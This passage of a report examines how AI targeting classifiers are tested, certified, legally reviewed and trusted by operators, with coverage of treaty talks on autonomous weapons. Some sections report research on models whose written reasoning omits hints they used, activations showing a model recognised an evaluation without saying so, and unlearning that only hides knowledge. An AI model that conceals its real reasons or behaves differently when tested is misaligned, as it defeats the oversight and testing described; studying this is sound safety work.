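Heat maps can also be wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the learned settings of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output end. A network scrambled like this can't recognise anything, so a map of its reasons should change drastically. The maps from some methods did, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed when the researchers scrambled the upper layers. They looked much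 like the output of a simple edge detector, which involves no training.

A map like that looks right to a tester because it traces the launcher neatly, even if the classifier depends on the bank. If a map wrongly indicates that the classifier relies on the bank, testers who check by editing banks out of 200 pictures waste an afternoon. A map that wrongly indicates the bank doesn't matter is worse, because nobody may think to run the test. It seems sensible to try the obvious edits whatever the map shows.

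A model's written reasoning can similarly omit what led to its answer. This matters more for a language model that ranks targets and explains its rankings in prose than for the drone classifier. Researchers often test for such omissions by putting a hint about the answer in the question and checking, when the model uses the hint, whether its reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models disclosed such hints less than 20% of the time. A targeting model might likewise rely on the word "launcher" in a file name but mention only axles and engine heat in its reasoning.

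Other results are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason this way, though it used only one kind of hint on one set of exam questions. Models also tend to reason faithfully when they can't do the task without writing out the steps, according to research summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). On easier tasks, they may keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Testers can check for this by cutting the reasoning short or planting a mistake in it. If the answer stays the same, the written reasoning probably had little effect on it.

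Checking a model's written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

### Reading a model's internal activity

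Since a model's own account may be incomplete, the alternative is to inspect its internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that the results of the company's earlier tools for this "don't speak for themselves". In the newer method, one copy of the model describes a list of numbers in words, and another tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards a close match, so the description has to contain information about the numbers.

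Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions for being true, so they checked their findings with other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as an evaluation, though its output did not mention this. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the 3/n rule may be unreliable, because even 3,000 clean trials may reveal little about how the model will behave in service. An ordinary image classifier is unlikely to have this problem, but a language model that plans strikes could.

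According to Anthropic's account, led by Lindsey, interpretability tools now help investigators work out why a model misbehaved and form the basis of monitors that the company already runs on its products. But the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and it has moved away from its old aim of fully explaining how networks work. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving practical problems.

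In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks are tangled. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one old image network made sense to people. When the design was updated with ordinary improvements, keeping the same size and training data, 99% to 100% did. Because this result concerns image recognition, it is more relevant to a drone than most work on language models. Still, Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis, and a tester who can read every neuron must still work out what thousands of them do together in a particular situation, such as a lorry driving into fog.

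For now, a certifier can use these tools to find reasons to doubt a system. They are much weaker grounds for declaring one safe.

### Simulation and field trials

Simulation can run thousands of trials overnight, including conditions that are rare, dangerous or expensive to stage, such as a sandstorm at dusk or a school bus beside a launcher. The 3/n rule then applies to the simulated world, which may differ from the real one in ways people don't notice. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that machine learning picks up fine detail that humans and older software ignore, so a simulator already approved for conventional software needs approval again, and may not get it. If the simulator draws every shadow too sharply, the classifier could be reacting to the shadows. Testers might find this by comparing heat maps of simulated and real pictures, or simply by checking whether the error rates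 match.

Field trials use real aircraft, weather and crews, but there are never many trials. Twenty flights without a failure only show a failure rate below about 14%, if each flight counts as one trial. Splitting 300 trials evenly among ten kinds of terrain leaves 30 for each, enough to show a rate below about 10% if none fails. Testers therefore rely on laboratory and simulated results, and use the flights mainly to check them. CNAS suggests that testers could fly more if safety rules written for crewed aircraft were loosened for uncrewed ones, since losing an uncrewed aircraft doesn't endanger a pilot.

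The manual comes closest to requiring an explanation in its rule that evaluators must consider how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including outside the conditions it was built for. But a crew might learn to do this through long practice, with no explanation on the screen.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) notes that problems found during testing have contributed to delays in weapons programmes, and recommends involving testers earlier and testing in repeated rounds. It found that Pentagon policy largely failed to require this on the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending. The department planned to revise its main testing policies by the end of 2026. A diagnostic tool that exposes the earth-bank problem in the laboratory rather than on the range could save months, but GAO did not measure any such saving.

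### Certification and assurance cases

Officials then have to decide whether the evidence justifies putting the classifier into service. One way to organise that evidence is in an assurance case, a structured argument for a claim about safety. Britain's Defence Standard 00-056 uses a version called a safety case, which must show that equipment is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The Pentagon guidebook has a looser equivalent, the "assurance package". Its contents depend on whose trust the developer needs and how serious the risks are.

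For the drone, the main claim might be that the classifier mislabels fewer than 1% of lorries in open desert by day. Several smaller claims would support it:

1. The test pictures represent the places where the unit will fly. The evidence is a record of where each picture came from.
2. The classifier made no errors on 300 independent lorries that its developers had never seen.
3. Its labels don't depend on the surroundings. The evidence is a set of edited pictures, perhaps with heat maps that suggested which edits to make.
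4. The software on the aircraft is the version that passed the tests.
5. The system warns the officer when conditions fall outside the approved list.

A reviewer can challenge each claim separately, which a single score doesn't allow. Only the third claim might need anything like an explanation, and tests on edited pictures could support it instead. If the supplier can't support that claim, the team can offer an alternative, such as narrower conditions of use or many more trials.

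Developers could also supervise the opaque network through what the guidebook calls runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor checks the network and, if it detects a problem, hands control to a safer but less capable component. For example, a munition might strike only if the network classifies a vehicle as a launcher and a plain rule confirms the vehicle's length and engine heat. Certifiers could then concentrate on the rule, although they would also have to test the monitor and the handover.

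Mathematical proof would be stronger than any of this, but current methods are still too limited. The guidebook cites a tool that proved safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, which is orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model. A proof also needs an exact statement of what the network should do. An engineer can specify that slightly dimmer light must not change an image's label, but nobody has defined "missile launcher" in terms of pixels.

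American and British rules both seem to allow an assurance case without explanations. The guidebook treats explanation methods as a possible source of evidence, and Britain's JSP 936 only recommends explaining outputs. Under the guidebook, officials reviewing an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 should ask whether gaps in the training data create an unacceptable risk of hitting the wrong target, and test results can help answer that. But neither government appears to have published a decision on an opaque targeting network, so outsiders can't tell whether a certifier has ever accepted an assurance case without explanations for a real weapon, or rejected one because nobody could explain the network.

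### Monitoring and new versions

Certification applies to one version of the software in the conditions that testers examined, and both can change. The Department of Defense manual requires plans to detect when incoming data starts to differ from the test data, and criteria for when to test again. Testers must also support returning to an earlier version. Much of this works without explanations. For example, if launchers made up 2% of labels in March and 9% in April, either the traffic on the road or the classifier has changed.

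Finding out what has changed may require diagnostic instruments in the fielded system, like an airliner's flight recorder. The guidebook suggests leaving them in even though they add weight and use power. It also discusses two crashes involving Cruise's self-driving cars, including one in which a car dragged a pedestrian. Investigators found failures in regulation, design, map updates and testing. Good records could have revealed at least three of those, which suggests that investigations depend heavily on traceability.

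Updates cause the most trouble for the statistics. According to the guidebook, every round of retraining changes a model's performance, and engineers generally can't predict by how much. Strictly speaking, the count of clean trials goes back to zero after each update. Testers can easily repeat a trial on 3,000 laboratory pictures but not months of flights, especially under the Department of War's order to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of release. Many of those models also fall outside the manual, which excludes generative AI until suitable test procedures mature.

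In principle, explanation could let testers reuse old evidence for a new version. If they could show that an update changed only how the network handles lorries, they might keep the launcher results and repeat the rest. Shone and Dunlap (2026) took a step towards this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by comparing each neuron in a retrained language model with its counterpart in the original. The comparison helped an auditor find behaviours that retraining had hidden in the model, but this falls far short of proving that nothing else changed.

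The same researchers tested methods of "unlearning", which is supposed to make a model forget dangerous information. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If a supplier retrains the drone classifier to ignore earth banks, the retraining might also only hide the classifier's reliance on them. The new version could then pass every test with banks in it but fail when a bank looked a little different.

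## Legal review and the autonomous weapons debate

Testing can show how often the drone classifier mistakes a lorry for a launcher. A lawyer then has to decide whether armed forces may lawfully use a weapon that makes such mistakes. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires the states that joined it to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". They must begin this review during study or development.

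Each state runs its own reviews, with no outside body to check them, and few states publish the results. The United States never joined the protocol but has reviewed new weapons under its own rules since the 1970s. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of talks in Geneva, Ukraine's delegate says that some members of the protocol have no review procedure, while some non-members have effective ones.

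Software that only advises people is a less certain case. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, include decision-support systems among those that states should review, and warn that users can change a system's purpose after legal review. Maven, for example, began as a tool for analysing video, but operators later used it for targeting, which a legal opinion on the video tool would not cover.

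### What the law asks of an attack

*Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Salmanowitz, 2018) gives two tests for identifying the few weapons that are unlawful wherever they are used. A weapon fails the first if nobody can direct it at a lawful target or control its effects, and the second if it is likely by its nature to cause unnecessary suffering. An autonomous munition built around the drone classifier would probably pass both, because a commander could use it lawfully somewhere, such as a desert with no civilians.

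The harder questions are about particular uses. The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, so the munition must tell launchers from lorries well enough where the commander releases it. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a city might justify some risk to a driver parked nearby, while destroying an empty one might not. Under the rule of precaution, attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and must call off an attack that turns out to be a mistake.

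A legal reviewer can't determine in advance whether an attack will be proportionate, because that depends on who is near the target that day and how much the target matters militarily. Assaad and Dorsey doubt that engineers can build safeguards for this judgment into software at all. Salmanowitz reports a more hopeful view, that commanders already use systematic methods to estimate civilian harm and so could set a limit for a particular mission and program the weapon to stay within it, though a person would still have to choose that limit.

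### How a weapon will behave, or why

These rules are mostly about effects, so a reviewer mainly needs to know how the weapon will behave. Suppose the munition recognises 95% of launchers and mislabels 1% of civilian lorries as launchers. Over a road with 5 launchers and 500 lorries, it would on average pick out 4.75 launchers and 5 lorries, so about half its choices would be civilian. Over a depot with 20 launchers and 10 lorries, it would on average pick out 19 launchers and 0.1 lorries, so about one choice in 200 would be civilian. The reviewer could approve the weapon for depots and forbid it on roads without knowing how the network works.

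Those percentages hold only in conditions like those of the test. Nobody has yet observed how the system behaves elsewhere, such as at the front with its earth banks, so an explanation has legal value as evidence about that behaviour.

Assaad and Dorsey go further. They would require explainability and auditability from the design stage, and they consider black-box models that nobody can interrogate "ill-suited for military decision-making". This is design advice, and they don't argue that Article 36 forbids opaque systems. They also accept that Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli targeting systems, could in principle pass a formal review, because they think the legal problems came mostly from how people used them.

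Explanations have a more practical use when a weapon's software is updated. Lawyers then have to decide whether the weapon needs a new review, and states in Geneva could not agree on a threshold. Some wanted a new review after any change with a "substantial" effect on how the weapon finds and attacks targets. New Zealand's delegate, in another United Nations transcript from the same week, objected that a state might need a review just to find out whether a change was substantial. An explanation of what the update changed could answer that question, but engineers can't yet give reliable explanations for large networks, so a careful lawyer would have to ask for new test results after each update.

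### Directive 3000.09

Some American autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials as well as a legal review. The Pentagon's rules for this are in Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a further revision. The directive's central requirement is that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that a person may assess the area and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without manual control.

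The 2023 directive requires the interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators". It also requires designers to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that suits the possible consequences of a failure.

The second requirement covers technologies and data sources rather than individual outputs, and it requires people, not the weapon itself, to be able to explain the technology. An engineer who could describe how the classifier learned, and from which photographs, might satisfy it without being able to say why the classifier labelled a particular lorry a launcher. The directive also doesn't define who counts as relevant, so the officer using the weapon might never hear the explanation.

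Both requirements apply to weapons with and without full autonomy, but only some weapons need senior review:

| System | Senior review under the 2023 directive? |
|---|---|
| Drone classifier that lists vehicles for an officer, who selects each target | No |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles attacking a crewed ship or a staffed base | No |
| Supervised weapon that defends an uncrewed vehicle or vessel against objects such as missiles | No |
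| System that jams enemy equipment without physical force | No |
| Munition that circles over a road and strikes whatever it labels a launcher | Yes |
| Supervised gun that selects people as targets | Yes |

The same opaque network could therefore require senior review if it were built into a munition, but not if it were used to support an officer's decisions. Decision-support systems are among the most common uses of AI in lethal roles, so most AI in these roles may never go through this review.

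A weapon that does need senior review goes through it twice. The Pentagon's heads of policy and of research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve it before formal development. Before anyone uses it in operations, it needs a second approval, with the head of acquisition replacing the head of research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that commanders can exercise judgment over the weapon, that it stays within limits on time and area, that its designers have reduced the chance and consequences of failure, and that testing and legal review are in order.

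An explanation could help a team justify the limits it proposes. If the team did not know what its network relied on, a sceptical official could cite the words "explainable by relevant personnel" as grounds for refusing approval. But the official could also approve the weapon based on its test results and accept a general account of the technology.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review, though not the legal review. Officials can most easily justify a waiver during a war, when commanders most want new weapons.

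Outsiders can't tell how often the requirement to explain has mattered, because the Pentagon has not published a list of the weapons it has approved, refused or excused from review. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it must send Congress's defence committees annual reports on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029, including any systems that received waivers. A newer law requires it to notify the committees of each waiver within 30 days, giving the reason and expected length. These notices are unclassified but not public. If the committees released them, researchers could check whether officials had ever used a waiver to get an unexplainable weapon into service.

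### Could explanations make more weapons lawful?

In 2018, when DARPA was about to assess the first phase of its explainable AI programme, Salmanowitz argued that explanations might ease several of the legal objections to autonomous weapons. She wrote that military officials had hesitated to deploy these weapons largely because the algorithms were black boxes.

On distinction, she accepted that an explanation would not help a weapon tell civilians from combatants, but it would show operators, in simulations, which cues the weapon used and how it handled unfamiliar ones. Lawyers could then argue about whether the weapon was accurate enough rather than whether anyone could predict its behavior. On proportionality and precaution, engineers might program a weapon to fire only if its own explanation met certain criteria. The weapon might also report that it had held fire because too many civilians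 were nearby. Responsibility would be clearer, since investigators could trace a bad strike to the person who had studied the explanations and chosen to delegate the task.

If she is right, explanation would speed adoption because legal reviewers could approve uses they now have to forbid. The proposal to let a weapon check its own explanation is the weakest part of the case. Some heat maps trace the outline of a vehicle whatever the network has learned, so a munition that relied on one would approve every shot. Her argument about distinction is better, but it also implies that explanations could slow adoption. If an explanation showed that the classifier depended on earth banks, a lawyer would forbid uses that good test scores might otherwise have justified.

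Several governments reply, more basically, that the law doesn't require explanations at all. The American delegation in Geneva said that humanitarian law contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon, and that any such duty should connect to the existing rules on attacks. India's delegate pointed out that "explainable" and "traceable" are not terms from that body of law. Israel went furthest, objecting even to a rule that attackers must be able to anticipate a weapon's effects. Its delegate argued that the law requires reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm from the information available, and that the unexpected often happens on a battlefield.

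This is largely right as a description of current law. An artillery officer may fire a shell without knowing any chemistry, provided the officer has good grounds for expecting where it will land and what is there. But a neural network, unlike a shell, may behave quite differently over a desert than over a forest. The less a commander can infer from past results, the more a legal judgment about effects depends on other evidence, which could come from an explanation of the system or from a larger set of tests.

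Pakistan's delegate said that people can judge a weapon's effects before an attack only if it is predictable and reliable, while traceability and explainability allow investigators to find out afterwards what happened and hold individuals accountable. Brazil made the same distinction. If they are right, the main legal benefit of an explanation comes after the strike, so it would give a reviewer only an indirect reason to approve the weapon sooner.

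### The treaty talks

The ICRC has asked for explainability in a treaty since at least 2021. That year it recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". For all others, it recommended human supervision and limits on the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use. Under this proposal, people must be able to explain the weapon's effects. A simple weapon could therefore fail if nobody could foresee what would set it off. A complex one might pass if its users confined it to a place they understood well.

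States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and a few other arms. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they gave a group of government experts three years to write "elements of an instrument", meaning material that states might later use to draft a treaty or a weaker document.

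The word "explainability" was added to the draft and removed several times. The campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision, listed it among the draft's core elements in early 2025, along with predictability, reliability and traceability. By December all four words were gone. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), as the experts' draft is known, instead prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit. It required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and said states should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces". States were also to use testing and training to ensure people understood what each weapon could and could not do. This approach is close to the position of the governments that say the law is about effects.

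Some delegates complained. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter on the talks, noted early in 2026 that participants wanted the lost language on predictability, traceability and reliability back. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, asked for explainability too, on the grounds that people can't adequately understand a weapon's effects without it. By the experts' last session, which began on 31 August, the chair had restored all four terms. The new clause said that weapons should operate in a predictable and reliable way, and that their functioning and effects should be predictable, explainable and traceable. The delegates then split:

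| Position on the clause | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Keep "explainable" | Pakistan, Brazil, Ireland, Austria, Belgium, Chile, Italy, Mexico, Peru, Armenia; also the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots |
| Keep it, with a qualifier such as "adequately" | France, Australia |
| Keep "explainable" but drop "traceable" | United Kingdom |
| Keep "predictable" and "reliable", with changes, but not "explainable" or "traceable" in their current form | India, Israel |
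| Define the terms before including them | Russia |
| Avoid treating undefined terms as technical requirements | United Arab Emirates |
| Replace the clause with testing for reliability, tied to existing law | United States |
| Delete "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" | China |

Supporters gave different reasons. Italy's delegate said that understanding how a weapon reaches a result helps people find and correct its biases. Ireland wanted the words in the text so that later negotiators could build on them. Britain wanted a weapon's performance, behaviour and outputs to be explainable to the people who decide on its development and use. It thought traceability was so closely related to explainability that dropping it would make the text clearer. The British defence ministry's own rules take the opposite approach, making most records compulsory and only recommending explanations.

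France supported the clause but warned that total explainability "may not always be possible or necessary" for weapons that use machine learning. A qualifier would make the requirement realistic and would also let each government decide how much explanation was enough.

China cited sovereignty as its reason, saying that countries' military circumstances differ and that the rules should not intrude on their domestic affairs. Yet its own Global AI Governance Initiative calls for developers to make AI in general more explainable. The United States likewise resisted an international clause while its own directive contained the word "explainable". Both positions may be consistent, since a government can want explanations from its suppliers without wanting to owe them to other governments. The United States also complained that much of the draft misstated existing law, so it wasn't objecting to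 explainability alone.

By 3 September the draft again lacked the word "explainable", though it still included "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable". According to that day's United Nations transcript, Chile's delegate regretted the omission but was ready to accept the draft. Stop Killer Robots did not understand why the word had been removed. In response to the complaint that nobody had defined explainability, a representative of Nottingham University proposed that it should mean understanding a weapon's inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. This definition is broader than knowing why a network gave one output, and good test results might largely satisfy it.

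The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the chair said that the risk-reduction measures rested on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects. Austria regretted that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey had stated for the record before the adoption that it did not accept that the report created new legal obligations or required anyone to share source code or training data. Without the code and data, an outsider would have little chance of checking another state's explanation.

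The elements would not have covered the classifier on the officer's screen in any case. They concern weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a person's intervention, and the chair stressed that a system's capability matters, not its main purpose. An opaque network that only proposes targets does not fit that description, however quickly the officer approves its proposals.

The experts had asked the convention's review conference, which met in Geneva that November, to endorse their elements and decide what to do next. Partway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, the ICRC urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. The conference did not agree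 to negotiate a binding ban, and Ziegler (2026) calls the outcome only a minimal consensus in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. No treaty yet requires autonomous weapons to be explainable, so a reviewer who wants an explanation has to rely on national policy.

### Restraint, legitimacy and distraction

Supporters of an explainability requirement expect it to keep some weapons out of service. A munition guided by an opaque neural network would fail, while a gun that fires at anything on a set trajectory and within a set range of speeds might pass. But the government that wants the weapon would also judge whether it passed. If the requirement included the word "adequately", a ministry eager for the weapon could accept a heat map and a short briefing as sufficient explanation.

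The requirement would still have some value even though its terms are undefined. The law of war already depends on vague words such as "excessive" and "feasible", and lawyers still use them to stop attacks. An explainability clause would similarly give a reviewer with doubts something to cite, though it would do little to restrain one without them. The resistance in Geneva is weak evidence that the clause would have constrained anyone, because governments might have feared that their weapons would fail, but they might equally have disliked agreeing to undefined terms.

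Critics such as Wood and Ferreira worry about the weapons that would pass an explainability test. A rule against unexplainable weapons implies that explainable ones are acceptable, and a minister could cite the certificate in parliament to answer moral objections. Many states in Geneva favour a "two-tier" approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Austria, one of the strongest supporters of a treaty, openly wants a protocol to "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". Any such line leaves some weapons on the acceptable side. Salmanowitz's essay shows how easily explanation can then shift the debate, since it treats explanation as a reason to ask whether a weapon is accurate rather than whether it is predictable.

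But those weapons don't need a new rule to become lawful. In 2018 Salmanowitz counted four fully autonomous loitering munitions already in use, all developed in Israel. Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to AI weapons and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. If states reject an explainability requirement, such weapons stay in service without having to be explainable.

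This addresses the legal concern better than the political one. A legislator who would have voted against an opaque munition might vote for an explainable one, even if both were equally lawful and accurate. This effect is plausible, but there is no well-documented case yet of a government approving an autonomous weapon because it was explainable. The cluster munitions treaty, which exempts some designs that meet technical criteria, is a closer historical comparison.

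Some opponents object to autonomous weapons no matter how explainable they are, because they believe a human being should make the decision to kill a person. Suppose the munition targeted people instead of launchers and accurately reported that it had fired at an adult who was carrying a rifle towards a checkpoint. The report would help an investigator, but it would not answer this objection. Defining "explainable" also takes time that diplomats could spend on whether to ban such weapons altogether, and the experts had only 30 days of formal meetings in three years.

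The organisations that raise the moral question don't seem to find the two aims incompatible. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots both want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and both supported the explainability clause. The moral question also faced an obstacle unrelated to explainability. When the experts discussed a passing reference to "ethical considerations", Canada asked to remove it from the rules on control because humanitarian law doesn't oblige states to consider ethics when they operate weapons, though it was willing to move the phrase to a passage on guidance. Several other governments wanted the text only to restate existing law, which would have left little room for the moral question.

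The complaint has more force inside a defence ministry. A programme manager can pay for a heat map, document it and present it at the next review, but can't settle whether a machine should select people to kill. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require the senior reviewers to settle that either. They have to establish that commanders can exercise appropriate judgment over the weapon, and a weapon that chooses its own human targets can still pass the review.

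## How explanations affect operators' trust and reliance

The officer using the drone classifier can still ignore it after lawyers and senior officials have approved it. Supporters of explainable AI expect explanations to make this less likely, but studies often confuse four outcomes. Stated trust is how much trust the officer reports on a questionnaire. Acceptance is how often the officer follows the classifier's advice. Joint accuracy is how often the officer and the classifier together reach the right decision. Willingness to field is whether commanders would put the system into service or give it more tasks.

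An explanation can improve an operator's opinion of a system without changing how much the operator relies on it, and it can increase reliance without improving accuracy. An officer checking a list of vehicles identified by an AI system might like seeing similar training pictures beside each one yet approve the same list as before, or might approve a longer list with more errors, such as drainpipes. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a review of 97 user studies, sorts them by whether they measured trust, understanding, usability or the joint performance of person and AI. None of those categories covers a decision to buy or deploy a system.

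### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA asked for proposals for its explainable AI program in August 2016 and ran the research from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes two military problems that motivated it. Intelligence analysts had to decide which recommendations to report from software that often raised false alarms. Operators of autonomous vehicles needed to know how a vehicle would behave before choosing its missions. DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a summary on the website of the Pentagon's operational test office, calls explainable AI "essential" if troops are to understand AI systems and "appropriately trust" them. Appropriate trust can mean trusting a system less if it does its task badly.

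Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams trained networks to learn features that people could name, some used more readable models, and others probed opaque models from outside. For the first round of experiments, the Naval Research Laboratory planned to have people do a task under four conditions: with an AI system that explained itself, with the same system giving no explanations, with the same system giving partial explanations, and with a conventional opaque system. Researchers would measure people's satisfaction, their task performance, whether their trust was appropriate, and the accuracy of their "mental model", or idea of how the system works.

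A team led by Charles River Analytics paired people with AI helpers in a small version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Participants played alone, then with the AI, then with the AI after it had been explained to them. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports that the team had to overcome "impressively wrong mental models", and that people with more accurate ones worked better with the AI. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since participants had already used the AI before it was explained to them.

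Another study shows that people can understand an AI system without making good decisions with it. Radiologists saw examples chosen to teach them how an algorithm diagnosed collapsed lungs, a common battlefield injury. They became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. An officer could likewise learn exactly when the drone classifier will label an object on the road a launcher without knowing whether it is one.

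About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, though researchers guided only 1,900 of them. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the programme's second manager, summarises the results. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. In a study of self-driving cars, letting people give the system advice raised trust significantly more than explanations alone did.

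The finding about wrong answers is the most encouraging for military use, because it suggests that explanations can help people catch errors. But the programme covered many tasks, and DARPA dropped its plan to have the teams compete on common problems. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) concluded in their retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, that no single kind of explanation suits everyone and that it remains difficult to measure whether an explanation works. The programme did not measure whether explanations led anyone to adopt a system sooner.

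### Stated trust

The best summary of the evidence on trust is *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Atf and Lewis searched for research published between 2017 and 2024 and kept 90 of 1,305 results. The correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.04, so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

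Results also varied across the studies, and Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of this variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Based on their figures, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.38, depending on the setting. An army therefore can't assume that adding explanations to a particular targeting system will raise trust noticeably, or by a predictable amount.

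Most of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, and people may give high ratings to bad explanations. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested this with a software assistant that taught people about chess. They concluded that most explanations make users more satisfied, whether or not the explanations are good. If the same is true of officers, a contractor could truthfully report that officers like a display that misleads them.

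People may also trust a system for reasons unrelated to its explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that showed residents their carbon footprints. Detailed accounts of the calculations made little difference to the residents, who trusted the tool mainly because researchers rather than a company had built it. Soldiers might similarly care more about who tested a classifier than about what its heat maps show.

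### Acceptance and accuracy

In a hospital experiment, staff generally liked an AI system's explanations, but the explanations hardly changed their decisions or their confidence. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, asked 16 staff, most of them ward managers, to each review 12 changes the system suggested to a shift plan, six with explanations and six without. On average, they accepted 4.50 of the suggestions with explanations and 4.44 of those without.

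With only 16 people, the study could have missed a modest effect. The explanations also gave little detail, and were often just a phrase such as "reduction of overstaffing". But eye-tracking glasses picked up a change that did not appear in the acceptance figures. With explanations on the screen, the typical share of time people spent looking at the AI's advice rose from 19% to 24%, while the share spent on the shift plan itself fell from 71% to 64%. The equivalent for the drone officer would be spending more time reading the AI's advice about the vehicle and less time looking at the vehicle itself.

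The same experiment tested charts showing the uncertainty in the AI's forecasts. Many people misread them, and average confidence fell from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. Lower confidence might be appropriate if a forecast is doubtful, but not if the reader has misunderstood the chart.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect of explanations in an online experiment, which analysed data from 283 people. Each person predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, then made a final choice after seeing the AI's suggestion. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. When it disagreed with their first choice, people switched 43% of the time. Compared with no explanation, written explanations multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 and bar charts by about 4.9. Highlighting the same information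 in the data table had no clear effect.

The written explanations did little to help people with no experience of AI tell good advice from bad. In this group, 77% switched when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. Among people with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%, so they were better at telling good advice from bad but also rejected more good advice. Across all conditions, accuracy rose from 65.5% before the advice to 72.3% after it. The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time, so people would have done slightly better by accepting all of its advice.

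Many participants barely read the explanations. In one explanation, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people shown it missed the instruction. The researchers admit that they hid it too well, in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone. But participants generally spent only about half as long on the AI's advice when it matched their own view. Officers would therefore pay the least attention to an explanation when they agree with the classifier, including when both are wrong.

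### Experiments with military participants

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) provide the closest military evidence in *What is Human in Judgment?* In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or younger who had attended university. The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Britain, China and Russia.

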